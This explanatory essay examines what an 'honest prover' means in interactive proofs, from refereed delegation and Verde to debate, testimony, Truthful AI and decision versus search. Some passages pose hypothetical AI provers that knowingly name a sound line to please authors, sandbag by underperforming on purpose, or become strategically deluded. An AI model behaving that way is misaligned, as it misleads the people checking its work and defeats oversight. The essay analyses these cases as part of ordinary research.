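# What counts as an honest prover when the prover is an AI system

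## What does "honest" mean for a server that runs a given program?

An interactive proof is a procedure in which one party, the prover, tries to convince another, the verifier, that a claim is true. The verifier lacks the time, memory or data to settle the claim alone and does not trust the prover, so it asks questions and checks the replies. Goldreich, in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, credits the idea to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff. Cloud clients and blockchains now use related procedures to check work done by strangers. AI safety researchers study interactive proofs because people may come to depend on AI systems for answers that no one can check unaided. A well-designed protocol might let a weak judge get the right answer from a strong machine.

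Such protocols usually come with a guarantee that holds for an "honest prover". Cryptographers use "honest" in a narrower sense that does not involve belief, whereas in everyday speech an honest person says what they believe. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) defines an honest prover as one that runs the algorithm the protocol specifies, while a malicious prover may depart from that algorithm in any way.

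### Completeness and soundness

Two conditions make a procedure a proof system. Write V for the verifier and x for the claim.

- **Completeness.** If x is true, there exists a prover P such that V accepts x with probability at least 2/3 after its exchange with P.
- **Soundness.** If x is false, then for every prover P*, V accepts x with probability at most 1/3 after its exchange with P*.

The thresholds are conventional. Running the exchange many times and taking the majority verdict pushes both kinds of error towards zero.

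To prove that 221 is composite, an honest prover sends the factor 13. The verifier divides 221 by 13, gets 17 with no remainder, and accepts. Completeness requires that such a message exist for 221. Soundness requires that no message pass the same check for 223, and none can, because 223 is prime.

The meaning of "honest" depends on the difference between "there exists" and "for every". Soundness must hold for every prover strategy, so the verifier's designer has to guard against strategies that nobody has thought of yet. Completeness requires only that there exists a strategy that convinces the verifier of true claims, and the honest prover is that strategy, written down as part of the protocol. Whether any actual machine follows it is a separate question. If a prover is sure of a true claim but argues for it in its own way, completeness doesn't guarantee that the verifier will accept, because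 it covers only the prescribed messages. It also places no restriction on how the prover obtained the factor 13.

### Refereed delegation

This definition is clearest when the client already has a program and only wants someone else to run it. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) let a weak client give the same computation to several servers and guarantee it the correct result as long as at least one of them is honest. A majority vote among the servers would need most of them to be honest. They had presented the protocol earlier, in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), and they trace the idea of a weak verifier facing rival provers, one of them honest, to work by Feige and others in the late 1980s.

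With two servers, if either one is honest, the client gets the correct result except with small probability, whatever strategy the other server follows. This guarantee combines "there exists" for the honest server with "for every" for the other.

The protocol works on a deterministic machine, one whose state (its memory and registers) before each step fully determines its state after. It also uses a hash function, which turns data of any size into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) restates the two-server version as follows.

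1. Both servers run the program from the same starting state and send the client a hash of the final state. If the hashes match, the client accepts the result.
2. If they differ, the client asks both servers for the hash of the state halfway through the run.
3. Where the halfway hashes agree, the client continues with the second half of the run; where they differ, with the first half. It then asks for the midpoint of that half, and so on.
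4. The search stops at a single step. The servers agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it.
5. The client carries out that one step and rejects the server whose claim does not match.

Suppose the program takes 2^30 steps, or 1,073,741,824. Server A runs it faithfully. Server B alters a value in memory at step 700,000,000 and continues from there, so the final hashes differ. The client asks both servers for a hash of the state after step 536,870,912, the midpoint. The hashes agree, so the client searches the upper half. The hashes differ at step 805,306,368, agree at 671,088,640 and differ at 738,197,504. Each round halves the remaining interval. After 30 rounds only one step remains, and the client has matching hashes for the state after step 699,999,999 and different hashes for the state after step 700,000,000. If each hash is 32 bytes long, the servers have sent a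 total of 1,920 bytes during the search.

The client still has to carry out the disputed step, and the machine's memory may be far too large for the client to handle. The servers therefore compute the hash of the state using a Merkle tree. They hash every word of memory, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat the pairing until one value remains at the top, which serves as the hash of the whole state. To show that a given word stood at a given address, a server sends the word and the neighbouring hashes on the path to the top, and the client recomputes the top value from them. A memory of 2^30 words requires 30 such hashes. One machine instruction reads and writes only a few words, so the client can check those words, perform the instruction, update the top value and compare it with what the server claimed.

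Server A cannot lose this game because it reports only true states. At every stage of the search, both servers agree on the state at the left end of the interval, so that state is true. They disagree on the state at the right end, so B's version is false. Both facts still hold after each halving. At the last step, B must therefore claim that a correct instruction leads from a true state to a false one, and the client sees that it does not. If B invents its midpoint answers as it goes, the search may end at a step other than the one where B first cheated, but it still ends at a false transition.

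Nehab and Teixeira calculate that the client's work grows only with the logarithm of the program's length and of its memory, while each server does about as much work as running the program takes. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a prototype, Quin, for Windows programs and tried it on live cloud servers. Several blockchain systems have since adopted the technique.

### What the honest server has to do

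In this protocol, the program, the input and the client's question determine exactly one correct reply, which a server obtains by running the machine up to the requested step. Server A does not have to know that B cheated at step 700,000,000, understand what the program is for, or judge which replies will persuade the client. The halving finds the fault without any insight on either side. An honest server only needs to have enough computing power to run the program and to run it faithfully.

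However, "enough computing power" can mean more than any real prover has, even when the prover's algorithm is easy to write down. In *Refereed Learning*, a client wants to know which of two black-box models makes fewer errors. Two provers help it find out, and the client looks up the true answer at only one point. The honest prover's algorithm is fully specified, but without prior knowledge of the models, a prover may have to query them at a number of points that grows exponentially with the length of the inputs. Canetti and colleagues show that no general protocol with the same precision avoids this.

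A server that submits the correct result and then defends it with a false hash is also dishonest under the definition, and the client needs protection from it as much as from a server with a wrong result. Nehab and Teixeira encountered this problem when they tried to settle disputes among hundreds of servers by a knockout tournament. Suppose that two servers submit the same correct final hash, and the organiser lets one of them represent both. If that server is colluding with the opponents, it can deliberately give a false midpoint hash and lose the match, which eliminates the correct answer. Their remedy is to make every server commit at the start to the hashes of all the states in the run, combined in another Merkle tree. Servers that share this commitment can then give only the same replies, so any of them can safely represent the rest.

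A server with a memory fault or a software bug also counts as dishonest, whatever its owner intended, because it departs from the prescribed algorithm. Beaver (1990), in *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems*, explains that accident and malice are treated alike because a reliable system has to survive the worst possible failure, which is best regarded as an attack. A guarantee against every strategy of the other server already covers whatever a broken chip produces. A server that runs the program correctly is honest in every respect that matters to the client, even if its owner would gladly cheat but has nothing to gain from it.

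Nehab and Teixeira's experiment shows how little this kind of honesty requires. They used an emulator (a program that imitates a computer) that gives the same sequence of states on any host, so running it unmodified was enough to be honest. To create dishonest machines, they wrapped the emulator in code that altered its state at a chosen step. One task computed electricity bills for 100 households and took about 10.2 billion instructions under Linux. A single honest party beat 300 dishonest ones in a tournament that lasted 128 minutes.

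### Faithful execution of machine-learning programs

Running a program faithfully takes no special effort on an ordinary processor, but it does when the program is a neural network, because two servers can run the same network without cheating and get different numbers.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the sum. In the common 32-bit format, adding 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −100,000,000 and 1 first gives a result that rounds back to −100,000,000, so adding 100,000,000 then gives 0. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of this arithmetic, split long sums across thousands of parallel threads, and different GPU models split them differently. A single differing bit gives a different hash. The client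 would then open a dispute between two servers that had both done what their owners thought the program required, and reject at least one of them.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to such programs. It addresses the rounding problem with a library called RepOps ("reproducible operators"), which makes the order of operations part of the program. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many terms. RepOps lets the hardware compute different entries in parallel, in any order, but adds the terms within each entry in a fixed sequence. Random draws come from a deterministic generator, so they are also the same on every server.

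Verde also changes the search, because a network's state can fill many gigabytes and hashing it after every training step would be slow. The servers save checkpoints at intervals and send the client their hashes. The client finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ, and the servers rerun only the interval before it, with finer checkpoints. They repeat this until one training step remains. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the servers repeat less than 6 per cent of the training. A second phase divides the disputed step into its operators, such as a single matrix multiplication, and compares hashes of their inputs and outputs to find the first mismatch. If the servers disagree about the wiring of the network or about an input, the client can tell which server is right from the specification and the earlier hashes. The client has to compute the operator only if the servers claim different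 outputs from the same inputs, and this takes about a hundredth of the resources that the model needs.

Reproducibility slows the servers down. On an A100, a data-centre GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, Arun and colleagues found that a Llama model of one billion parameters took 58 per cent longer for inference (running a trained model) and 67 per cent longer for training. On the smaller T4, the same model took 218 and 374 per cent longer. Using two servers doubles the computing time, but the total stays below ten times that of the plain run, whereas a cryptographic proof from a single server takes at least ten thousand times as much. These figures apply to 32-bit arithmetic on one GPU per server. Large models commonly run across many GPUs and at lower precision, and Arun and colleagues left the many-GPU case to future work. The guarantee fails if every server is dishonest, for instance because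 they all rent the same faulty data centre.

Within those limits, Verde certifies that a given model, with given weights, produced a given output from a given input. It does not certify that the output is true. Suppose a client asks a language model whether a mathematical proof is valid, and the model outputs "yes" although the proof has a gap. A server that returns "yes" is honest. If the server corrected the answer to "no", it would be departing from the program, and the client would rule against it.

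### From servers to debaters

Debate, which AI-safety researchers proposed in 2018, is meant to establish the true answer to a question. Two AI systems take the place of the two servers and argue for opposing answers before a judge, either a person or a smaller model, who could not have settled the question alone. They take turns, and each may attack a specific statement in the other's argument. If all goes well, the dispute narrows to one point small enough for the judge to check, much as the halving search narrows a billion steps to one. Canetti and colleagues call debate a related area of research with very different methods and goals from their own, and they describe the existing delegation protocols as suited to fully specified, deterministic computations. A debater is given a question and a side to argue, but no program to run that would produce its next sentence.

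## What is asked of an AI prover beyond following a program?

Suppose the editor of a mathematics journal wants to know whether a 600-line proof is valid. Line 412 divides by a quantity that can be zero, so the proof is invalid. The editor has no time to read the whole proof, but she can check whether any single line follows from the lines it cites. She sets a protocol for an AI prover. If the prover claims that the proof is invalid, it must name a faulty line, and she checks only that line. She accepts the claim if the line does not follow and rejects it otherwise.

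The honest strategy is to name line 412. Mathematically, this strategy is complete, because the rule "name a faulty line" specifies a correct reply for every invalid proof. But a server could not run it as a program, because nobody can write down steps that reliably find the faulty line in a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose. The prover has to rely on whatever abilities it gained in training.

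To play the strategy, the model therefore has to do four things. It has to find the answer, which here includes finding the flaw. It has to state what it believes. It has to defend the answer in the form the protocol allows, by naming a line that fails the editor's check. It also has to make the effort, since a model that can do the first three may not use its ability.

### One rejected claim, four explanations

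Suppose the prover claims that a proof is invalid and names line 430 as the error. The proof is invalid, but the editor finds that line 430 follows from the lines it cites and rejects the claim. A failure of any one of the four demands could have led the prover to name the wrong line.

- **Finding.** The model read every line with care, passed over line 412 and misread line 430, which it takes to be false.
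- **Sincerity.** The model spotted line 412. Its training had rewarded verdicts that pleased the authors of proofs, so it named a line that it knew to be sound.
- **Defending.** The model tried the theorem on small cases and found one where it fails, so it knows that the proof must be wrong somewhere. It can't trace the counterexample back to a line, and the editor accepts only line numbers. Line 430 is its best guess.
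- **Effort.** The model would have found line 412 in an hour of computing. It stopped after a minute and named the first line that looked odd.

If the model in the last case deliberately performed below its ability, AI researchers would call that sandbagging. The counterexample case is part of a wider problem, the gap between deciding a question and proving the answer to someone else.

The editor's decision depends only on the message she receives and the check she makes. Both are the same in all four cases, so no rule she applies to the record can distinguish them. She would also see the same record if the proof were valid and the prover had raised a false alarm. She learns from the rejection that line 430 is sound, but learns nothing about line 412.

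To find out more, she has to go outside the protocol. She could give the model more computing time, or let it submit a counterexample instead of a line number. If it did better with more time, that would suggest it had made too little effort or has an ability that takes time to use. If it did better with a counterexample, that would suggest it had trouble defending its answer. If the result stayed the same, neither test would rule out insincerity, because a model that loses on purpose can do so again in the follow-up.

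### Sincerity and competence in the philosophy of testimony

Philosophers separated some of these demands long before anyone made them of AI systems. Their subject was testimony, the ordinary business of learning things because someone says so. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, opposes the view that a hearer may presume any speaker trustworthy, without assessing her, unless strong evidence against her turns up. Fricker defines what the hearer has to assess. A speaker who asserts P is trustworthy with respect to that utterance if and only if

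1. the utterance is sincere, and
2. the speaker is competent about P on that occasion, meaning that if she were sincerely to assert P, then P would be the case.

If a speaker asserts P and is both sincere and competent in doing so, then P follows. Neither condition is enough alone. A sincere witness may mistake one twin for the other, and a competent witness may recognise the right twin but lie by naming the other. Fricker ties the definition to a single utterance because a hearer can often tell that a particular statement is sincere even when the speaker is frequently insincere. She adds that a speaker's general record is not always enough to justify trust in a particular statement. Similarly, a model's success on a thousand earlier proofs is evidence about whether its next verdict is correct, but does not settle it.

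Fricker also holds that insincerity is easier for a hearer to detect than incompetence. Few people are expert dissemblers, so insincerity often shows in the speaker's manner, whereas an honest mistake gives no such sign. To judge competence, the hearer usually has to know something about the speaker's talents and failings. But Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, argues from psychological research on the detection of deception that monitoring people for trustworthiness does no better than trusting them blindly. If he is right, people already have trouble telling liars from those who are mistaken when they can see a face and hear a voice, and the editor has only a line number.

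Bernard Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) draws a similar distinction in ethics between two basic virtues of truth, Accuracy and Sincerity. A person with Accuracy does their best to acquire true beliefs, and a person with Sincerity says things that reveal what they believe. Accuracy sounds like Fricker's competence, but it requires taking care rather than getting the matter right. The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a villager who shouts that a bear is coming when the figure approaching is an enemy in a convincing bear suit. The villager has looked carefully and says what he believes, but his report is false.

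Colin McGinn, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, gives a case of the opposite kind. A man persuades himself by wishful thinking that he will win the lottery, and then he wins. His belief was true, but he deserves no credit for it. McGinn concludes that the duty behind both virtues is to respect the evidence, and that nobody can reasonably blame someone who does this and still ends up with a false belief.

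For a prover, Accuracy is about how much effort it makes, and competence is about whether it finds what it is looking for. A model that makes a thorough effort can still miss line 412, and one that makes little effort can find it by luck. The editor cares whether the model finds the line, so it doesn't help her that McGinn excuses a speaker who is careful but mistaken.

Fricker and Williams don't need to require that a speaker defend her claim, because in testimony the hearer ends up taking the speaker's word. A sincere and competent speaker has done her part once she has spoken. The verifier in an interactive proof doesn't take the prover's word. The model with the counterexample is sincere when it says that the proof is invalid, and it knows that the proof is invalid, but it still loses. Checking protects the editor from liars, but it also turns away some speakers who deserve belief.

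### Truthful AI and honest AI

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) extends the distinction to AI systems and states it in logical form. It defines three properties, each of which must hold for every statement S.

- A system is **truthful** if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- A system is **honest** if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- A system is **undeluded** if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

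An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful, because it believes whatever it states and whatever it believes is true. A truthful system is not necessarily honest, since it could in principle state only truths while disbelieving some of them, like the would-be liar Fricker mentions who utters a truth without knowing it. Evans and colleagues nevertheless think a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest. They also call systems "truthful" if they rarely state falsehoods, because no system that says much can avoid every mistake.

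They recommend that society hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, not just honesty, for reasons that apply directly to provers. Testing honesty requires knowing what a system believes, and a developer could evade the test by building a system whose beliefs nobody can read. An honesty standard may also leave no one responsible. A company's spokesperson can sincerely repeat something her colleagues know is false, and an AI system made of interacting parts could likewise produce falsehoods without any one part saying something it disbelieves.

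Their third reason is what they call strategic delusion. Suppose training rewards a model for approving proofs and penalises it for saying what it does not believe. The model can earn the reward and avoid the penalty by coming to believe that line 412 is sound. It would then pass every test of honesty and still mislead the editor. Evans and colleagues point out that this could happen by accident in training or because a developer intended it.

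A pure truthfulness standard would punish a system for mistakes that no system could have avoided, so they propose a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Whether a statement is negligent depends on the information the system had and on what contemporary AI can understand, but not on why the system made it. A prover that called the 600-line proof valid would be negligent if current systems could readily spot the division by zero, whether it had lied, skimmed or blundered. If no current system could spot the flaw, the same verdict would be excusable.

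A protocol requires more of its honest prover than full truthfulness. Evans and colleagues note that a system with no beliefs that never states anything satisfies all three definitions. Developers therefore want the system to state any given truth when someone asks about it, as well as to state only truths. Evans and colleagues compare these two aims to completeness and soundness in formal logic, where a complete system derives all truths and a sound one derives only truths. An interactive proof also requires completeness. If the editor's prover refuses to answer any question, it never tells her anything false, but it violates completeness because it never gets a true claim accepted.

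### The behavioural and the psychological reading

Writers on AI use "honest" in two senses, and in many cases a prover is honest in one sense but not the other. In the behavioural sense, which cryptographers use, a prover is honest if it follows the prescribed strategy. A server with a faulty memory chip therefore counts as dishonest, as does a prover that makes an error of judgement. In the psychological sense, a prover is honest if it does not say anything it believes to be false, so a prover that makes a sincere error is still honest.

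| Why the prover named line 430 | Behavioural reading | Psychological reading |
|---|---|---|
| It misread the line | Dishonest | Honest |
| It knew the line was sound | Dishonest | Dishonest |
| It had a counterexample but could not locate the flaw | Dishonest | Honest, if it offers the line as a guess |
| It stopped reading early | Dishonest | Honest, unless it claims to be sure or to have read the whole proof |

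The behavioural reading is the right one for proving theorems. It refers only to messages, so a mathematician can state exactly what the honest prover sends and calculate how often the verifier accepts, without deciding whether a neural network has beliefs. It is much less useful to a developer who wants to improve the prover, because it groups four faults with different remedies under one word.

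For that purpose the psychological reading is better. A model that misreads lines needs more skill, but more skill will not stop a model from lying and may make its lies harder to catch. Honesty does not automatically improve with skill. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest in this sense. A belief-based definition also helps to predict how a model will behave outside the protocol, where no editor checks its lines. But it cannot supply the premise of a completeness theorem, because knowing that a prover never says what it disbelieves does not tell us how often the editor will accept its true claims.

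Some research uses "honesty" to cover both ability and sincerity. *BEHONEST* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024) counts self-knowledge, non-deceptiveness and consistency as three aspects of a language model's honesty. To test consistency, it gives a model the same task in five formats that differ in details such as spacing and capitalization, and measures how much the model's accuracy varies. A model whose accuracy drops when the capitalization changes has a defect of ability, and it can score badly without saying anything it disbelieves. In another test, the experimenter asks whether the model is sure of its answer, suggests a randomly chosen wrong one, and asks the question again. A model that then drops a correct answer would also make a poor prover, but its reply alone does not show whether it changed its mind or merely gave way, so the test does not settle whether it was sincere.

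### How the demands combine

Some invented numbers show how far apart the two readings can be for a single model. Suppose that a prover always makes the effort and finds the flaw in 90 per cent of invalid proofs. When it has found the flaw, it says so sincerely in 98 per cent of cases. When it has done both, it gets its claim accepted in 70 per cent. The chance that it meets all the demands on a given proof is

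0.90 × 0.98 × 0.70 ≈ 0.62.

This model looks very honest on the psychological reading, since it misreports what it has found only once in fifty cases, but on the behavioural reading it is honest 62 per cent of the time. Perfect sincerity would raise that figure only to 63 per cent, while increasing defending from 70 to 90 per cent would raise it to 79 per cent. If the model also failed to try on one proof in ten, and lost all of those, the original 62 per cent would fall to 56 per cent.

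Refereed delegation needs only one honest server. Suppose one honest AI prover were also enough, and the editor hired two with these success rates. Each fails with probability 0.38. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.38 × 0.38, or about 0.15, so at least one is honest in about 85 per cent of cases. If they fail on exactly the same proofs, as two identical copies of a model might, at least one is honest in only 62 per cent of cases, the same as with a single prover.

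Real pairs of models could fall anywhere between these extremes. Two models trained on much the same texts might miss the same flaws but differ in how well they argue. If their failures to find flaws are fully shared and their other failures are independent, at least one is honest in about 81 per cent of cases. Adding more such provers brings the figure closer to 90 per cent but never above it, because the remaining tenth of the proofs contain flaws that none of them finds.

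A prover that lies for a reason can choose when to lie, but the calculation treats lies as random, like misreadings. If the prover lies in one proof out of fifty, the harm can be small or great, depending on how important those proofs are.

### When two sincere provers agree

When both provers miss the same error, it does more damage than the percentages suggest, because the record doesn't show it. Suppose the editor asks two provers whether the proof is valid. Both read it carefully, miss the error in line 412, and reply that it is valid. In refereed delegation, the client accepts a result as soon as the servers' final hashes match, so under a protocol with the same rule, the editor accepts the proof. The search for a disputed step never starts, because it requires two claims that differ.

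With the invented numbers, both provers miss the flaw in one case in a hundred if their errors are independent, and in one case in ten if their errors are fully shared. Servers that run a given program face much less of this danger. Two unrelated memory faults would almost never produce the same wrong hash, so an accident nearly always shows up as a disagreement. But two provers that both get a yes-or-no question wrong always agree, because there is only one wrong answer.

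Such a case does not contradict any theorem, because the guarantee requires at least one prover that is honest in the behavioural sense. Neither of these two was, although both said what they believed. The editor cannot tell this from their agreement, since two provers that had correctly judged a sound proof valid would have sent her the same replies.

The editor could guarantee a dispute by assigning sides, as debate does, and telling one prover to argue that the proof is invalid. That prover would then be arguing for a claim it does not believe, so its sincerity would no longer indicate whether what it says is true. This would help the editor only if the prover came to line 412 while looking for something to attack.

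## Is a prover that knows the answer able to prove it?

The prover with the counterexample knew that the editor's proof was invalid, but it could not name the faulty line. Suppose it could also tell whether any given stretch of the proof contained a faulty line. It would check lines 1 to 300, find them sound, check half of the remaining lines, and continue in this way until it reached line 412, after at most ten checks. The prover knows the right answer to the editor's question in both cases, but in the second it can find the faulty line because it can also answer many related questions.

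Complexity theorists, who study how much computing a problem requires, separate knowing an answer from being able to prove it by giving the prover an oracle, a black box that answers every question of one kind correctly. They ask whether a prover with otherwise modest computing power can use those answers to convince a verifier. If it can't, having the correct answer isn't enough for such a prover to prove it.

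### Where a decider is enough

Bellare and Goldwasser (1994) made the question precise in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*. A language L is the set of inputs for which the answer is yes, and the prover needs to be able to decide whether an input x belongs to L. They call a proof system for L competitive if this ability is also sufficient. The system must meet the usual completeness and soundness conditions, and the honest prover must run in probabilistic polynomial time with an oracle for L. This means that the prover may toss coins and that a fixed power of the input's length bounds its running time. The limit does not apply to cheating provers, because Bellare and Goldwasser wanted to measure how hard it is to give a correct proof without lowering the standard of proof.

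Satisfiability has a competitive proof system. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of true or false for its variables makes it true. Take

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z) and (not x or not z).

A satisfying assignment would convince the verifier, but the decider returns only yes or no. The prover recovers the assignment by fixing one variable at a time.

1. It sets x to true. The formula now requires both z and not z, so the decider returns no. Since the original formula is satisfiable, x must be false.
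2. With x false, it sets y to true. The decider returns yes, so the prover keeps that value.
3. It sets z to true. The third clause fails and the decider returns no, so z must be false.

The prover sends "x false, y true, z false", and the verifier checks the four clauses. A formula with n variables takes n queries. Satisfiability belongs to NP, the class of languages whose members all have a short proof, or witness, that a verifier can check in polynomial time. Bellare and Goldwasser note that a decider also yields witnesses for all NP-complete languages, which are the hardest in NP.

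The method relies on the decider being right about the simplified formulas as well as the original one. Suppose a model acts as the decider and is right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors. On a formula with 100 variables, it answers every query correctly only about 37 per cent of the time. One early mistake can leave the prover with a formula that no assignment satisfies.

A prover can also convince a verifier without producing any witness. Two graphs (networks of points and connecting lines) are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. The relabelling proves that two graphs are isomorphic, but nobody knows of a short certificate for every non-isomorphic pair. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found an interactive proof that two graphs are not isomorphic.

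1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, relabels its points at random, and sends the result.
2. The prover replies which graph the verifier chose.
3. They repeat this k times, and the verifier accepts if every reply is right.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the scrambled graph matches only one of them, and the prover uses the decider to find out which. If they are isomorphic, the scrambled graph could equally have come from either, so even an all-powerful prover can only guess. It passes k rounds with probability 2^−k, which is less than one in a million for k = 20. The honest prover convinces the verifier by identifying the chosen graph every time, which it could not do reliably if the graphs were isomorphic, and it never has to explain how they differ.

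### Squares and non-squares

Bellare and Goldwasser describe a similar game for squares in modular arithmetic. A number x is a square modulo N if some y² leaves the same remainder as x when divided by N. Among the numbers that share no factor with 15, only 1 and 4 are squares modulo 15. To let the prover show that 2 is not a square, the verifier picks a random r and sends the remainder of either r² or 2r². The remainder is 1 or 4 for r² and 2 or 8 for 2r², so a prover with a decider for squares can tell which one the verifier chose.

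A prover can show that 4 is a square by sending 2. For a large N, however, every known proof of this kind requires the ability to factor N, and nobody knows whether a decider for squares would help with factoring. So the decider is enough to prove that a number is not a square, but it may not be enough to prove that a number is a square, even though squares have the short certificate.

The prover can get around this if both sides already know that N is the product of a small, fixed number of distinct odd primes. When N is 15, the eligible numbers fall into four groups, according to whether they are squares modulo 3 and modulo 5. The product of two numbers is a square modulo 15 exactly when they come from the same group. To prove that 4 is a square, the prover first uses its decider to find one number from each of the three groups of non-squares, say 2, 7 and 11. It plays the coin game to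 show that these numbers and their pairwise products are all non-squares, so the three numbers must come from different groups. It then shows that 4×2, 4×7 and 4×11 are also non-squares, so 4 is in none of those three groups and must be a square.

The number of groups doubles with each extra prime, so the method becomes infeasible when N has many prime factors. Bellare and Goldwasser considered the general case their most interesting open question.

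### Languages that are easier to decide than to prove

Bellare and Goldwasser also showed that being able to decide a language is probably not always enough to find witnesses for it. EE is the class of problems that a machine can solve in time 2^(c·2^n), where n is the input's length and c is any constant. NEE is the class of problems whose yes answers have certificates that a machine can check within such a time. If EE and NEE differ, there is a language in NP for which search does not reduce to decision, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm can use a decider for the language to find witnesses, whatever sort of witness one chooses.

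If NEE is not contained in BPEE, some language in NP has no competitive proof system, even an interactive one that uses randomness. BPEE is the class of problems that a randomised machine can solve in the same doubly exponential time with a small chance of error.

The construction makes members of the language so rare that the decider reveals almost nothing. It starts with a problem in NEE but not in EE, and pads each k-bit input with zeros until it is 2^(2^k) bits long. A four-bit input becomes a string of 65,536 bits. Checking a certificate takes polynomial time in the new length, so the padded language is in NP, but solving it still takes more than polynomial time.

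Suppose an algorithm could find witnesses for the padded language with a decider's help. Only 30 strings of up to 65,536 bits have the right form, and the decider's answer for any other string is always no. We could therefore run the algorithm without a decider, trying both answers whenever it queries a well-formed string. The number of runs is polynomial in the input's length, and if the input belongs to the language, one of them produces a witness. This would decide the language in polynomial time, but the language was constructed so that no polynomial-time algorithm can decide it.

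These theorems rest on unproven assumptions that imply P differs from NP, but Bellare and Goldwasser could not derive them from that more familiar conjecture. The language is also artificial, and it cannot be NP-complete, because a decider for any NP-complete language can be used to find witnesses. So the result gives good reason to believe that a prover can know an answer without being able to prove it, but it doesn't identify a natural question where this happens. Bellare and Goldwasser's best candidate was whether a number is a square modulo N.

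### Using a program to check itself

Blum and Kannan had asked a closely related question about software. Someone has a program that is supposed to answer every question of some kind and wants to know whether its answer on one input x is right. In the definition that Bellare and Goldwasser restate, a checker is a fast randomised procedure that may run the program on any inputs. It must accept with probability at least 2/3 if the program is right on every input, and with probability at most 1/3 if the program is wrong on x.

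For graph isomorphism, the two kinds of proof described above provide a checker. If the program answers that two graphs are isomorphic, the checker uses further queries to build the relabelling, one point at a time. If the program answers that they are not, the checker secretly scrambles one of them and tests whether the program can tell which one it scrambled. In general, a language has a checker whenever both its yes and no answers have competitive proofs.

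Nobody knows whether the converse holds, because a faulty program is easier to catch than a cheating prover. The program's reply to a question doesn't depend on what the checker asked before, whereas the prover can adapt its replies to the conversation so far. Still, the assumption that rules out competitive proofs for some language in NP also rules out checkers for some language in NP.

A checker is only required to accept when the program is right on every input. If the program is right about x but wrong about the other graphs the checker asks about, the checker may reject a correct answer.

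### Proving that nothing satisfies a formula

For satisfiability, a yes answer is easy to prove, but a no answer is hard because the prover has to show that none of the 2^n possible assignments works. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes the standard approach, which uses a procedure called sum-check to count the satisfying assignments and show that there are none.

Take the formula "(x or y) and not x and not y". With 1 for true and 0 for false, it becomes the polynomial

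P(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x)(1 − y),

which equals 1 at every satisfying assignment and 0 at every other. The prover claims that the values of P at the four assignments add up to 0.

1. The prover sends g(x) = P(x, 0) + P(x, 1), which works out as x − x².
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 0. It picks a random value for x, say 3, and computes g(3) = −6.
3. The prover sends h(y) = P(3, y). The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = −6, picks a random value for y, say 5, and computes h(5) = −56.
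4. The verifier works out P(3, 5) for itself, also gets −56, and accepts.

In practice all the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. A prover that lies about the count has to send a wrong polynomial at some point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d values, so a random value almost always exposes the lie.

The prover learns from a satisfiability decider that P is 0 at all four assignments. It doesn't learn that g(3) is −6, because no assignment gives x the value 3. The prover works out g by adding two terms in this example, but with 100 variables it would have to add 2^99 terms by the direct method.

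Bellare and Goldwasser reported that every known interactive proof for problems as hard as this one required a prover that could do more than decide the problem, and that the weakest prover known to suffice needed an oracle for counting. *From Proof Complexity to Circuit Complexity via Interactive Protocols* (2024) still assumes that small circuits can count in order to show that they can compute the prover's moves. There appears to be no protocol yet in which the prover needs only a decider for satisfiability.

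Researchers have instead reduced the computation needed by a prover that has reached its answer by a known method. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) also uses the word "competitive", but compares the prover with a particular algorithm. A protocol is competitive with an algorithm if the prover takes at most polynomially longer than the algorithm on the same input. The paper gives a competitive protocol for a version of the Davis–Putnam procedure of the 1960s, which derives new clauses from old ones until it reaches a contradiction. Modern solvers are several orders of magnitude faster than Davis–Putnam, so the protocol was not yet practical.

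*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to any proof that derives a contradiction in this way. The provers' running time is proportional to the length of the derivation times the number of variables. On formulas with up to 250 variables, the provers took about 150 times as long as the solver picosat. That is slow, but far faster than building a full truth table, which would have about 10^75 rows for 250 variables. The verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than a conventional proof checker.

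In these protocols, however, the verifier has to trust two provers not to exchange information, or trust one prover to answer certain queries without regard to earlier ones. The verifier cannot check either condition, so the paper recommends the protocols for catching errors but not for security against an attacker.

### When the prover has the working

A solver that keeps its derivation has a record of how it reached the answer, which a decider does not provide. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum built a proof system that uses this record. The verifier specifies the computation as a circuit, a network of elementary operations arranged in layers. The protocol runs a sum-check for each layer, but these sums range over the operations in the layer, whose results the prover has already computed by running the circuit. An honest prover therefore needs only polynomial time if the computation does.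 The verifier does far less work still, so proof systems of this kind are called doubly efficient.

A weaker guarantee can make proving easy for a wider range of statements. *Computationally Sound Proofs* allows false statements to have proofs, as long as finding them is practically impossible. A prover can then construct a proof of a true statement in roughly the time it takes to decide the statement, and checking the proof takes much less time. The prover builds the proof from the steps of the deciding computation, so a black box that returned only the verdict would not give it enough to work with.

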